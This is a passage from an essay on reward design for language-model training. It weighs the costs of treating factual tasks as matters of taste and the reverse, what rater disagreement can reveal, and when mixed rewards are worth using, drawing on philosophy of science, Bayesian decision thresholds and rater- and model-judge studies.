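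Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He replied that stating a probability of 0.69 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.69, which again requires deciding how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the strongest against his own view. The objection has some practical force in reward design, because someone has to decide how many raters to hire before reporting a probability, and a sensible decision depends on how bad a mistake would be.

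Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, takes this further with a case from toxicology. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1990, seven pathologists re-examined slides of the rats' livers. They used a new classification meant to make the work clearer, but they still couldn't readily agree on which slides showed tumors and settled the matter by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, and one who calls them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous. Regulators, who see only the counts, can't correct for either habit. Douglas concludes that scientists should consider the consequences of error while they classify the data as well as at the end. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also argues that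 scientists can't avoid value judgments when they advise policymakers.

People who label tasks face borderline cases too, such as two answers that may or may not conflict. If the labelers resolve these with the costs in mind, the costs enter the 90 and 40 percent figures, and the designer who then applies the threshold counts them twice. The labelers can often avoid this by recording the vote, such as four to three, instead of the verdict, so that q reflects their doubt. Douglas is right that some choices can't be passed on this way. A two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, and nobody who used its results could recover the certainty that a larger study would have given.

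The separation also has a mathematical limit. According to *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, if the model can represent the truth, then with enough data the best policy is to threshold its estimated probabilities. If it can't, the best solution changes with the cost ratio, so a single set of probabilities won't serve every user equally well. Jeffrey's doctor and vet might then need different analyses of the same tests.

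### Asking a language model to apply the threshold

A developer with millions of prompts will probably have a language model sort them, and might instruct it to call a task evaluative only if it is more than 80 percent sure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes a similar instruction for factual questions. The model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.8, a mistake loses 4 points and a correct answer gains 1, the same ratio as T = 4 and I = 1.

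Models may not follow such an instruction. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions. Telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20 to 91 percent at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but abstentions fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the reply format and hardly at all to the threshold. Moon notes that four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' tests did abstain more at higher thresholds, though at 0.75 and 0.9 each would have scored better by never answering.

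These experiments test whether a model knows an answer, and models may be better or worse at sorting tasks by kind. Still, it seems safer to have the model report a probability and let ordinary code compare it with T/(T + I). This also keeps the costs out of the prompt, where they might influence the model's estimate. Moon tried the equivalent for trivia, using questions with known answers to adjust the models' confidence and then applying the threshold outside the model. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly beat the abstention instruction. At 0.75, it did worse than the instruction when the adjustment came from a different set of questions, so a developer would have to repeat the adjustment for each new kind of prompt.

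### If the costs have no common scale

One may object that nobody can say how many times worse a collapsed ceiling is than a slanted answer about labor unions. Kalai and colleagues concede something similar about their penalties, which would ideally reflect real harms. They consider that impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They settle for stating a threshold openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, and comparing a model's behavior across several thresholds.

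A reward designer can do something similar by working backwards. The decision changes when T/I equals the odds that the task is evaluative. If q is 0.90, the odds are 9, and an approval reward is the right choice unless treating the task as taste is more than nine times as bad as imposing an answer. A committee that can't agree whether the ratio is 3 or 5 may still agree that it is below 9. If q is 0.78, the odds are about 3.5, and the committee's disagreement matters because an approval reward is the right choice at a ratio of 3 but not at 5.

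Where it does matter, the designer can replace each number with a range and check whether the decision stays the same across those ranges. The table shows this check for the running example, with T between two and six times I, a starting probability of 0.2 or 0.5, and observations that may or may not overlap.

| Starting probability | Observations | Resulting q | T = 2 × I (threshold 0.67) | T = 4 × I (threshold 0.80) | T = 6 × I (threshold 0.86) |
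|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Overlap | 0.47 | Factual | Factual | Factual |
| 0.2 | Independent | 0.69 | Evaluative | Factual | Factual |
| 0.5 | Overlap | 0.78 | Evaluative | Factual | Factual |
| 0.5 | Independent | 0.90 | Evaluative | Evaluative | Evaluative |

If the designer is confident that the starting odds are even, it is most useful to find out whether the observations overlap, because if they are independent, the choice is the same at every cost ratio in the table. If the starting probability is 0.2 and the observations overlap, there is no point in arguing about the costs, because they don't change the choice. In the remaining rows the choice depends on the cost ratio, and the designer should say so.

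Ranges don't fully answer the objection that the two harms can't be compared even roughly. But anyone who raises it still has to assign a reward, and each assignment implies a limit on the ratio of T to I. A developer who uses an approval reward for a drug question at q = 0.69 acts as if T were less than 2.25 times I. If the same developer writes an answer key for a poem at q = 0.90, they act as if T were more than nine times I, for a task where hardly anyone gets hurt. It would be hard to defend both choices, even for someone who rejects a common scale.

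### What a probability of "no right answer" means

Jeffrey illustrates probability with the ice on a lake. Someone who gives 4 to 1 odds that it is thick enough to skate on can go and find out. Nobody can check in this way whether a moral question has a right answer, so it's unclear what would make a q of 0.69 correct. Moral realists hold that such questions have right answers, and other philosophers disagree. A firm realist might start at q = 0.02 and a firm opponent at 0.98. If we treat the two observations as independent, the realist ends at 0.16 and the opponent above 0.99, so the evidence about raters has narrowed their disagreement only a little.

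Jeffrey reports that the leading school of statistics in his day thought that in many cases no numerical probability could be justified. One alternative is the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which needs no starting probability and picks the policy whose worst case is least bad. With T = 4 and I = 1, the worst-case loss is 4 for always treating tasks as evaluative and 1 for always treating them as factual. If tasks are treated as evaluative only when both observations are present, the average loss is 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 for a factual task and 0.28 × 1 = 0.28 for an evaluative one, so the worst case is 0.32. If the observations overlap, the worst case rises to 0.80, which is still lower than for either fixed policy.

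Jeffrey considers minimax too pessimistic as a general rule, though reasonable when extreme caution is needed. Minimax also removes only one of the disputed numbers. The designer still needs to know how often evaluative and factual tasks each show disagreement, and can only estimate those rates from tasks that someone has already classified. Arithmetic and goldfish poems are easy to classify, but classifying moral questions means taking a side in the philosophers' dispute over which kind they are.

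For those questions, it may help to ask only how likely it is that a developer could show a designated answer to be correct. A realist who thinks there is a truth about abortion can admit that no company can certify it. To the realist, the question is a hard-to-verify task, and writing an answer key too early risks repeating Facebook's mistake about the origin of the virus. The realist and the realist's opponent can both reject the key, although they would still disagree about whether raters' approval is a suitable substitute.

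### Who sets the costs

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that whoever chooses T and I chooses the outcome. At q = 0.69, a ratio of 4 makes the task factual and a ratio of 1/3 makes it evaluative. A company that wants its own view of labor unions in an answer key can get it there by claiming that sycophancy about unions is very harmful.

Douglas's case shows how much can depend on who requests a re-evaluation. The paper industry requested the 1990 re-reading of the rat slides, which led to a lower estimate of dioxin's risk, and Maine relaxed its regulation. The standards for classifying rat tumors had changed for scientific reasons since the earlier reading, so the lower estimate doesn't prove that anyone was biased. But outsiders couldn't easily tell how much of the reduction came from better standards and how much from more lenient judgments.

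Every procedure implies some costs, even if nobody sets them. Standard classifiers, as Elkan notes, use a threshold of 0.5, which amounts to setting T equal to I. StepFun sends prompts to preference training when nobody can check the answer, however likely they are to have a right answer. This works like a threshold of zero, as if treating fact as taste had no cost, though nobody at the company has to believe that. Rudner's complaint about scientists who make such judgments "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" fits this case well.

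He wanted scientists to state their value judgments, and a developer can do the same by publishing the range it used for T/I, the estimate of q and the ratio at which the decision would change. Critics can then argue with the ratio, though they still have no say in setting it. The developer can also have one group estimate q without knowing which reward will follow, and another set the costs. Such blinding has limits. In the dioxin study, the pathologists could recognize signs of liver poisoning under the microscope in two of the dose groups, and a labeler who reads a prompt about unions can guess what is at stake.

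## What rater disagreement can and cannot show

Philosophers debated what persistent disagreement proves long before reward models existed. The best-known argument is about morality and comes from J. L. Mackie's 1977 book *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*.

### The argument from disagreement

Some societies approve of monogamy and others don't. Mackie thought that people's ways of life explain this difference better than the possibility that some societies have a clearer perception of an objective fact about how people ought to marry. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout quotes him as writing that people "approve of monogamy because they participate in a monogamous way of life", and not mainly the other way round. If he was right, moral codes would vary like this whether or not objective moral facts existed, so we don't need such facts to explain what people believe.

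Mackie's argument from moral disagreement is an inference to the best explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, he started from the observations that moral views vary enormously and that moral disputes are often unusually hard to resolve. Farr's *How Queer* gives a cruder, deductive version: if there were objective values, moral codes would be uniform; they aren't uniform, so there are no objective values. The same reasoning would imply that there are no scientific facts, because scientists disagree too.

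Mackie's answer to the comparison with science was that scientists disagree because they speculate on inadequate evidence, and he found it hardly plausible that moral disputes arise that way. So the argument depends, as Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) puts it, on the claim that disputes about values persist in ways that disputes about facts do not. By Bayes' rule, persistent disagreement favors Mackie's conclusion only to the extent that such disagreement is more probable if there are no objective answers than if there are.

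His critics reply that moral disagreement may be quite probable even if there are objective moral facts. David Brink, who defends such facts, argued in the 1980s that people who disagree about morals often disagree about ordinary facts, such as what a policy would do, or reason badly from the facts they have. He also allowed that some moral questions may be ties, so someone who believes in moral facts needn't claim that one side of every dispute is right. David Enoch (2009), in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, points to self-interest. Accepting a demanding view of what the rich owe the poor might require someone to give away a lot of money, which gives them a motive to find fault with the argument for it.

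John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008), in *How to Argue about Disagreement*, call such accounts "defusing explanations" and look for disagreements they can't explain. Their main example comes from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on honor in the United States. In one experiment, employers around the country received a letter from an invented job applicant who had either killed a man who taunted him about an affair with his fiancée or stolen a car. Southern and western companies replied more sympathetically to the killer than northern ones did, but not to the thief. Doris and Plakias argue that ignorance, partiality and bad reasoning don't readily explain the difference, so it may be a fundamental disagreement about values.

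That reading is reasonable but may be wrong. Nisbett and Cohen trace the southern code to herding communities, where a man who let an insult pass could expect thieves to take his animals. People who grew up with that code may still differ from others in what they believe happens to a man who backs down, which is a factual question.

Raters can disagree for the same reasons. Someone who thinks muscle turns into fat is missing a fact, and a contractor who wants to remove a wall has an interest in hearing that it is safe. When raters disagree, a designer has to rule out such causes before inferring that the question has no right answer.

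### Disagreement without a mistake

A reward designer also needs a slightly different conclusion from Mackie's, that neither side of a disagreement on an evaluative task is mistaken. Mackie held that moral claims assert objective facts that don't exist, which would make both sides of the monogamy dispute mistaken.

Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), gives this second idea an exact definition. A faultless disagreement is one in which

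(a) A believes that p, and B believes that not-p

(b) neither A nor B has made a mistake

In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse was a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the work well and have thought about it. It seems each has exactly the view she ought to have, and neither would gain by changing it.

Kölbel then gives a short proof that this can't happen. If Matisse was better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he wasn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. The same proof works for any disagreement.

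Anyone who thinks that both women are right has to give something up. One option is to say that they don't disagree, because each is only reporting what she prefers. Kölbel objects that people distinguish between judging something better and preferring it. I may think on Monday that Matisse is better, look at more paintings, and decide by Wednesday that I was wrong, although I was right on Monday that I preferred him. Another option is to say that judgments of taste express feelings and are neither true nor false. Kölbel argues that the simple form of this view leaves no disagreement to explain, and that if its defenders give such judgments a logic, someone can rebuild the proof without the word "true".

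His own solution changes the rule about mistakes, so that it is a mistake to believe what isn't true *from one's own perspective*. People's perspectives can legitimately differ on whether sardines are tasty, but not on how many chairs are in the room. Even on matters of taste, he doesn't think every disagreement is faultless. A man who ranks one film star's looks above another's because he has forgotten what the other looked like has made an ordinary error. So some raters' votes can be wrong even when the task is evaluative.

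Other philosophers use "faultless" in a weaker sense. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends the view that in at least some such cases one side's belief is false, and the disagreement is faultless only because both sides followed the right norms in forming their beliefs. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that someone who believes in moral facts can accept blameless moral disagreement in this sense. According to Davis, in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, Crispin Wright once held that people with the same standards and all the relevant information could disagree faultlessly in this sense, although only one of them was right.

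Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, describe the inference that if disagreements about a subject are faultless, there are no objective truths about it. This is plausible if "faultless" means that nobody believes anything false, but it fails if the word means only that people have been careful. When two specialists disagree about the database flaw, both may have been careful, but one of them is wrong. A designer can observe that raters were careful and well informed, which is evidence for the weaker kind of faultlessness. The stronger kind would make the task evaluative, but nobody can observe it directly.

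Probabilities raise a similar difficulty. Kölbel mentions two people who disagree over whether Brazil will *probably* win the World Cup. If they started from different probabilities, each may be responding correctly to the evidence. Whether Brazil will win is still a factual question, like the question about life on Mars.

### Why a 60/40 vote is weak evidence

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers and 60 of them choose A. One explanation is that the question is factual, A is correct, and each rater has a 60 percent chance of getting it right. Another is that the question is a matter of taste, and 60 percent of the population the raters come from prefer A. If the raters vote independently, every possible result is equally probable under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the vote split doesn't favor either one.

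Hiring more raters doesn't help, because a thousand of them would only measure the share more precisely, at about 60 percent, and both explanations would fit as well as before. The vote also doesn't rule out a third explanation, that the question is factual and 60 percent of raters share a misconception.

The vote becomes informative if the designer knows how accurate the raters normally are. Suppose specialists are right 95 percent of the time on questions like this one, and ten of them split six to four. If their errors are independent, a factual question would produce that split about once in a thousand times. If tastes were divided 60/40, the split would occur 36 percent of the time. These figures strongly favor taste, but only if the question is of normal difficulty. An unusually hard factual question would also divide the specialists, and designers have trouble classifying hard questions.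 The hypothetical ratio of 2.25 used earlier for disagreement also came from assumed rates for whole classes of tasks, and a designer could not calculate it from the votes alone.

Asking the same raters again can help distinguish guesses from settled views. If raters guess afresh each time between two answers, with a 60 percent chance of being right, they will repeat their earlier answer only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Raters with a settled taste will nearly always repeat their answer, but so will raters with a settled misconception.

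Raters can also disagree because they are answering different questions. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) separate ambiguity, where information is missing, from what they call polyphony, where several perspectives are valid. If a text begins "Berlin decided", one labeler may mark Berlin as a place and another as an organization, since the name can stand for the German government. A line in the instructions would settle which label to use. The sentence "I hate boomers" is clear, but people still differ over whether an age group can be a target of hate speech. Khurana and colleagues also note that disagreement on factual matters can come from misread instructions or inattention. Preference data contain both overlooked errors and differences over style.

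Agreement among raters doesn't prove that their answer is correct, or that the question has a correct answer. If five raters are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, all five will be wrong about 1 percent of the time. If all five learned the answer from one source that is right 60 percent of the time, they will all be wrong 40 percent of the time. Raters can also agree because they share a taste. Nearly everyone would prefer a competent poem to a page of random letters, but that doesn't mean a request for a poem has one correct answer.

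### Separating hard questions from differing raters

A designer who has more than a vote count can ask where the disagreement comes from. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labeling as a form of measurement, as psychologists treat test scores. A label can be wrong because the item is hard, because the labeler consistently leans one way, or because the labeler was tired that day. For subjective tasks, they add the possibility that each labeler has their own stable interpretation and no single label is correct.

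They tried to tell these situations apart using a dataset called VariErr. It covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label in writing. Two months later, the same four judged the pooled labels and explanations, without knowing who had written them, and accepted or rejected each one. Chew and colleagues fitted the following model to 7,710 of these judgments:

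log-odds that a judge accepts a label = baseline + item effect + labeler effect + judge effect + labeler–judge pair effect

The pair effect measures whether one person accepts another's labels more often than the first person's leniency and the second's general quality would predict. Chew and colleagues expect most of the variance to lie between items if there is a single shared truth, because some items are hard for everybody, but expect labelers and pairs to vary far more than items if people have their own truths. The table gives the variance of each effect and the chance of acceptance when that effect alone is one standard deviation below average. The baseline chance is about 90 percent.

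| Source of variation | Variance | Chance that a judge accepts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Judge (how strict the person is) | 1.16 | 77% |
| Item (how hard the pair of sentences is) | 0.94 | 78% |
| Labeler–judge pair | 0.23 | 86% |
| Labeler (how acceptable the person's labels are) | 0.02 | 89% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one, but their own criterion gives a more mixed result. A single truth would require items to dominate the variance, which they don't. But if truths are individual, labelers and pairs should together outweigh items, and they account for only about a tenth of the variance in the table.

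The largest component is how strict each judge was, which is poor evidence of differing truths. Two teachers marking the same arithmetic homework would also differ in strictness if one gave credit for untidy working and the other didn't. The estimate is also rough because there were only four judges. The pair effect is more interesting because it could reflect people reading sentences in the same way, but in four of the model's 16 pairs, people judged their own labels. If people tend to accept their own reasoning, that would produce some pair variance even without shared interpretations.

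In a separate analysis, Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error only if the labeler later rejected it. By that measure, error rates varied a lot between labelers but hardly at all between items. On ambiguous items, labelers were more likely to depart from the consensus but less likely to reject their own earlier labels. Chew and colleagues take this to mean the labelers found their readings coherent. The pattern does suggest that many disagreements weren't slips, because people who misread a sentence often notice on a second look.

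### Stable mistakes

But a rater can stand by a wrong answer. In one of Chew and colleagues' illustrations, two people check the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The person with less medical knowledge marks it false both times. In the data, this error looks the same as a settled difference of opinion.

Model judges give a clearer case. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. When comparing particular qualities, two of the smallest models chose whichever answer came second about 80 percent of the time. No one would call this very stable tendency a perspective, but someone who saw only one order could easily have mistaken it for one.

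Pairs of raters can share a stable mistake too. Chew and colleagues point out that two people may agree because they both give too much weight to words that appear in both sentences, or because they learned from the same examples. Specialists might also form one cluster and novices another, and the pattern would then reflect who knew more. For these reasons, they describe their diagnostic as evidence for differing interpretations, not proof.

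The diagnostic is therefore better at ruling out settled differences of value than at establishing them. If people contradict their own earlier answers as often as they contradict one another, a designer has little reason to believe in such differences. Stable disagreement could still come from stable errors, and checking for those requires information about the raters, such as their training, or about the question itself.

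### Testing for a shared answer key

Anthropologists have had a similar problem. Someone studying a community's beliefs about illness can ask its members, but doesn't know the accepted answers in advance and so can't tell which members know them. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed a method, now called cultural consensus analysis, that estimates the accepted answers and each member's knowledge of them at the same time.

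Take a series of yes-or-no questions and suppose that one answer key applies to everyone. Each person knows the answer to a share D of the questions and guesses the rest, getting half of the guesses right. D is that person's *competence*. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time has a competence of 0.2. For any two people i and j,

2 × (share of questions on which they match) − 1 = D(i) × D(j)

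This lets an analyst grade people without the key. Suppose Ana and Ben match on 72.5 percent of the questions, Ana and Carla on 59 percent, and Ben and Carla on 55 percent. The left-hand side is 0.45, 0.18 and 0.10 for the three pairs. Multiplying the two figures that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.81, the square of her competence. Her competence is therefore 0.9, which means she answers about 95 percent of the questions correctly. The same calculation gives 0.5 for Ben and 0.2 for Carla. The analyst can then reconstruct the key by giving Ana's answers the most weight.

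With more people, analysts can test the assumption of a single key, because one set of competences has to reproduce the matches between all of them. They use factor analysis to find the smallest number of underlying patterns that would explain the matches. By a common rule of thumb, a single key is plausible if the first pattern is at least three times as strong as the second and nobody has a negative competence.

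Raters divided by taste can show a different pattern of agreement from raters making factual errors, even when the vote counts are the same. Suppose 60 percent of raters belong to one camp and 40 percent to another, and the camps give opposite answers to every question. Each question then splits 60/40, and a random pair of raters matches on 52 percent of questions on average, as it would if every rater independently got facts right 60 percent of the time. But each actual pair matches on every question if the two raters share a camp, and on none otherwise. The analysis shows one strong pattern but gives the minority a competence of −1, so the data fail the second part of the rule.

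The method rests on assumptions that often fail for raters. Their errors must be independent once the key is fixed, and each rater's competence must be the same on every question. If raters all share a misconception, the analysis will put it in the key and give a low score to anyone who knows better. This isn't a fault for the anthropologists, who want to know what a community believes. Romney, Weller and Batchelder applied the method to Guatemalan women's beliefs about diseases. The women's answers fitted a single key on which diseases were contagious, but not on which called for hot or cold remedies, and neither result shows which beliefs were true.

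The analysis can also miss a small minority with its own view. Suppose two camps give unrelated answers, so that people from different camps match half the time by chance. With camps of 60 and 40 percent, the first pattern is only 1.5 times as strong as the second, and the analysis rejects a single answer key. With camps of 80 and 20 percent, it is four times as strong, so the analysis accepts a single key and gives the minority a competence of zero, as if its members had been guessing. A designer who used that key would impose the majority's view and could cite the statistics as a reason to ignore everyone else.

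Poor fit is just as hard to interpret. If nobody can answer a set of questions, such as whether various large programs contain flaws, the answers will be near-random and show no shared pattern. The method therefore needs raters who know something about the subject, and it needs the same people to answer many questions. Preference datasets often have only three to five ratings per prompt, frequently from different people for each prompt.

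### What judges see and what they value

Asking raters to compare specific qualities of two answers, as well as pick the better one, might separate factual disagreements from evaluative ones. Two people can agree that one answer is clearer and the other more thorough, and still choose differently because they care about different things. Cao and colleagues call judging the qualities *perception* and weighing them *prioritization*. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources and asked the 21 model judges which answer in each pair was better. In separate queries, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, including clarity, humor and factual accuracy. A judgment about a quality counted only if the model picked the same answer when the order of the pair was reversed.

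They estimated each judge's priorities with a formula much like the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that the judge chooses answer A = constant + sum over qualities of (weight × direction)

The direction is 1 if the judge thinks A has more of the quality, −1 if it thinks B does, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. Suppose two judges agree that A is clearer and B has more detail. If the constant is zero, a judge with a weight of 1 on clarity and 0.5 on detail has a 62 percent probability of choosing A. The other judge, with those weights swapped, has a 38 percent probability of choosing A.

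Cao and colleagues found many cases like this. Excluding the two small models that favored the second answer, judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 percent of their usable comparisons of qualities. In one example, 19 judges compared two replies about working out at home. Eight chose A and eleven chose B, but all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on which was more insightful chose A. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 disputed cases, agreeing on 92.8 percent of comparisons of qualities but only 57.6 percent of winners, though Cao and colleagues selected those cases by hand.

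The judges agreed least about facts, where they should have agreed most if disagreement were a sign that a task is evaluative. The table shows agreement among all 21 judges, including how often both judges in a pair gave usable answers after choosing different winners.

| Quality | Agreement when judges chose different winners | Both answers usable in those cases | Agreement over all pairs of answers |
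|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 14.8% | 83.0% |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.0% | 9.9% | 88.1% |
| Hallucination rate | 89.2% | 13.6% | 89.0% |
| Harmfulness | 91.5% | 5.0% | 92.1% |
| Humor | 92.2% | 4.8% | 92.3% |

When judges chose different winners, they agreed least about correctness and most about creative qualities, out of the 14 groups of qualities that Cao and colleagues defined. A designer who assumed that low agreement marks a matter of taste and high agreement a matter of fact would mistakenly reward factual accuracy by approval and grade humor against an answer key.

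Part of the gap comes from looking only at judges who chose different winners. Correctness strongly influences the choice, so judges who agree about it usually pick the same winner, and the comparison leaves those cases out. Across all pairs of answers, the gap is much smaller, but judges still agree less about factual accuracy than about humor. This is probably because a judge can see which of two answers contains jokes but may need outside knowledge to see which contains an error.

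The figures for harmfulness and humor also rest on few cases. Most answers are neither harmful nor funny, and judges probably gave consistent readings mainly when the difference was obvious. Judges agreed strongly on hallucination rate, a factual quality that measures how much an answer makes up, so low agreement is not a reliable sign of a fact either. The overall finding that judges agree on qualities depends on how one counts. If one counts the cases where a judge had no consistent view as a third possible answer and corrects for chance, judges agreed slightly less about qualities than about winners.

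There is better evidence that priorities matter. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges gave usable answers on at least 20 of the same qualities and agreed on every one, they still chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time. The researchers also estimated how much weight each judge gave each quality. A judge's weights were very similar when estimated from different halves of the data, and weights differed between judges even when all judges received the same readings of the qualities. One version of Google's Gemma model gave empathy more weight than correctness, while a later version gave following instructions more weight than correctness.

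These weights are inferred from the judges' choices, since no judge stated its priorities. A judge may have noticed something outside the 87 qualities, or thought an error serious that another thought trivial. A low weight on correctness isn't necessarily a legitimate difference in values. If the question was about a drug dose, it is a reason to stop using that judge.

Cao and colleagues also adjusted the weights to match each source's own labels, but the results are too uneven to sort factual tasks from evaluative ones. New weights should improve agreement if judges differ from a standard only in their priorities, but not if they lack knowledge. Average agreement with the labels rose from 62.1 to 78.5 percent on one set of human preferences and fell from 73.2 to 70.9 percent on JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness. But it also rose by 7.8 points on another set with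 correctness-based labels, and it hardly changed on another set of human preferences.

### Observations that carry more weight

A designer can learn more about a disagreement by changing the conditions under which raters judge. If raters disagree because some of them lack information, giving them all the same evidence should shrink the disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that disagreements about what a sentence implies often persisted when they collected more ratings and varied how much context raters saw. This makes missing context a less likely cause of those disagreements, though still a possible one.

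Factual disputes can also survive shared evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same two studies on a factual question, whether it deters murder. One study suggested that it does and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and the students reported that their views had moved further apart. So a disagreement that survives shared evidence is only weak evidence that the raters differ over values, unless the shared evidence is good enough to settle the facts and the raters have read it fairly.

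A disagreement that shrinks as people learn more about the subject is probably factual. Doran and Zimmerman (2009) asked earth scientists whether human activity contributes significantly to changes in global temperature. Of the 3,146 who responded, 82 percent said yes, as did 75 of the 77 who specialized in climate and published mostly on it. In a Gallup poll cited in the paper, 58 percent of the American public said yes. The main danger in this inference is selection. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 72 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion leaned toward theism, compared with about 15 percent of philosophers overall, but believers may be more likely to choose that specialty. Training can also produce agreement about taste, if a profession teaches its members what to admire.

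Differing priorities are the most direct sign of an evaluative question, provided that people state them separately and agree on the facts. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy volunteers about treatment for cancer of the larynx. Surgery offered better odds of survival but took away normal speech, which radiation preserved. From the volunteers' attitudes toward longer life and artificial speech, the researchers calculated that about 20 percent would choose radiation. Everyone had the same survival figures, so the choices differed because of what the volunteers cared about.

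When raters disagree about the facts, a link between their values and their answers doesn't make the question evaluative. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) found that Americans' values predicted whether they thought most scientists agreed about climate change, even though what most scientists think is a fact that a survey can establish.

Later events sometimes end a dispute. In 1980, the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would not become more expensive over the next ten years, after adjusting for inflation. Their prices fell, and Ehrlich paid. An outcome like this is strong evidence that the question was factual, but that question may be narrower than the one people care about. The bet was part of an argument over whether the world had too many people, which continued because it depends partly on what kind of life people want. Disputes can also end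 because fashions change, so a painter's rise in reputation doesn't prove that earlier critics made a factual error. Evidence from later events also tends to arrive too late for a training run, although a designer can study old disputes to learn which kinds such evidence tends to settle.

The number of these observations a designer needs depends on how much worse one error would be than the other. The table shows which conclusion each observation supports.

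| Observation | Direction | Empirical support | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disagreement survives shared evidence | Evaluative, weakly | Pavlick and Kwiatkowski: disagreements often persisted with more ratings and varied context | People may read the same evidence in favor of their own side, as in Lord, Ross and Lepper's study |
| The disagreement shrinks with expertise | Factual | Doran and Zimmerman: 82% of earth scientists and 97% of publishing climate specialists gave the same answer | Specialists may share a selection effect or a taste learned in training |
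| Answers follow people's stated priorities, and people agree on the facts | Evaluative | McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker: the same survival figures led to different treatment choices | Values can also shape factual beliefs, as Kahan and colleagues found |
| Later outcomes settle the dispute | Factual | Simon and Ehrlich's bet on metal prices | The outcome may settle only a narrower question |

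## Rewards for uncertain and mixed cases, and checks after training

A designer who is only 69 percent sure that a task is evaluative doesn't have to choose between an approval reward and an answer key. Some automatic classifiers handle similar uncertainty by declining to answer and passing the case on. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for when to do so. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) states it, a classifier should decline when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from declining. Chow treated all mistakes as equally bad, and later researchers extended the rule to unequal ones.

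The third option in reward design is a mixed reward, which checks the factual parts of an answer and leaves the rest to people's preferences. Suppose again that treating fact as taste costs 4 and imposing one answer costs 1, and that a mixed reward costs 0.5 whichever kind of task it turns out to be. If p is the probability that the task is factual, then

expected cost of an approval reward = 4p

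expected cost of an answer key = 1 − p

expected cost of a mixed reward = 0.5

The mixed reward beats the approval reward when p is above 0.125, and it beats the answer key when p is below 0.5. Between those values it is the best of the three.

| Probability that the task is factual | Approval reward | Answer key | Mixed reward | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Approval reward |
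| 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.50 | Mixed reward |
| 0.31 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Mixed reward |
| 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Answer key |

The third option can make weak evidence worth collecting. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with overlapping observations, acting on the evidence raised the total cost from 500 to 540. Giving the 460 tasks that showed both observations a mixed reward instead of an approval reward lowers the total to 370, with 230 from those tasks and 140 from the 140 evaluative tasks that still get an answer key.

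These results assume that a mixed reward has a cost of 0.5, which may be too low. Splitting tasks takes specialists' time, checkers make mistakes, and the preference part of the reward can still favor pleasing errors that the checker misses. At a cost of 0.7, the mixed reward is best only when p is between 0.175 and 0.3, and at 0.8 it is never better than both alternatives. The cost may also be higher for factual tasks. If it is 1.5 on a factual task and 0.5 on an evaluative one, the range shrinks to between 0.167 and 0.25, and a task with p = 0.31 should get an answer key.

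Franc and colleagues note that the loss assigned to declining can be hard to set. A designer can instead fix the share of prompts to split by hand, such as 10 percent. They prove that the best policy still ranks cases by expected loss, so the team should split the prompts on which the better of the two simple rewards has the highest expected loss. With losses of 4 and 1, these are the prompts with p close to 0.2.

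The team could also drop uncertain prompts from training, but users will still ask such questions, and the model will answer them with habits it learned from other prompts.

### Splitting a question about a mortgage

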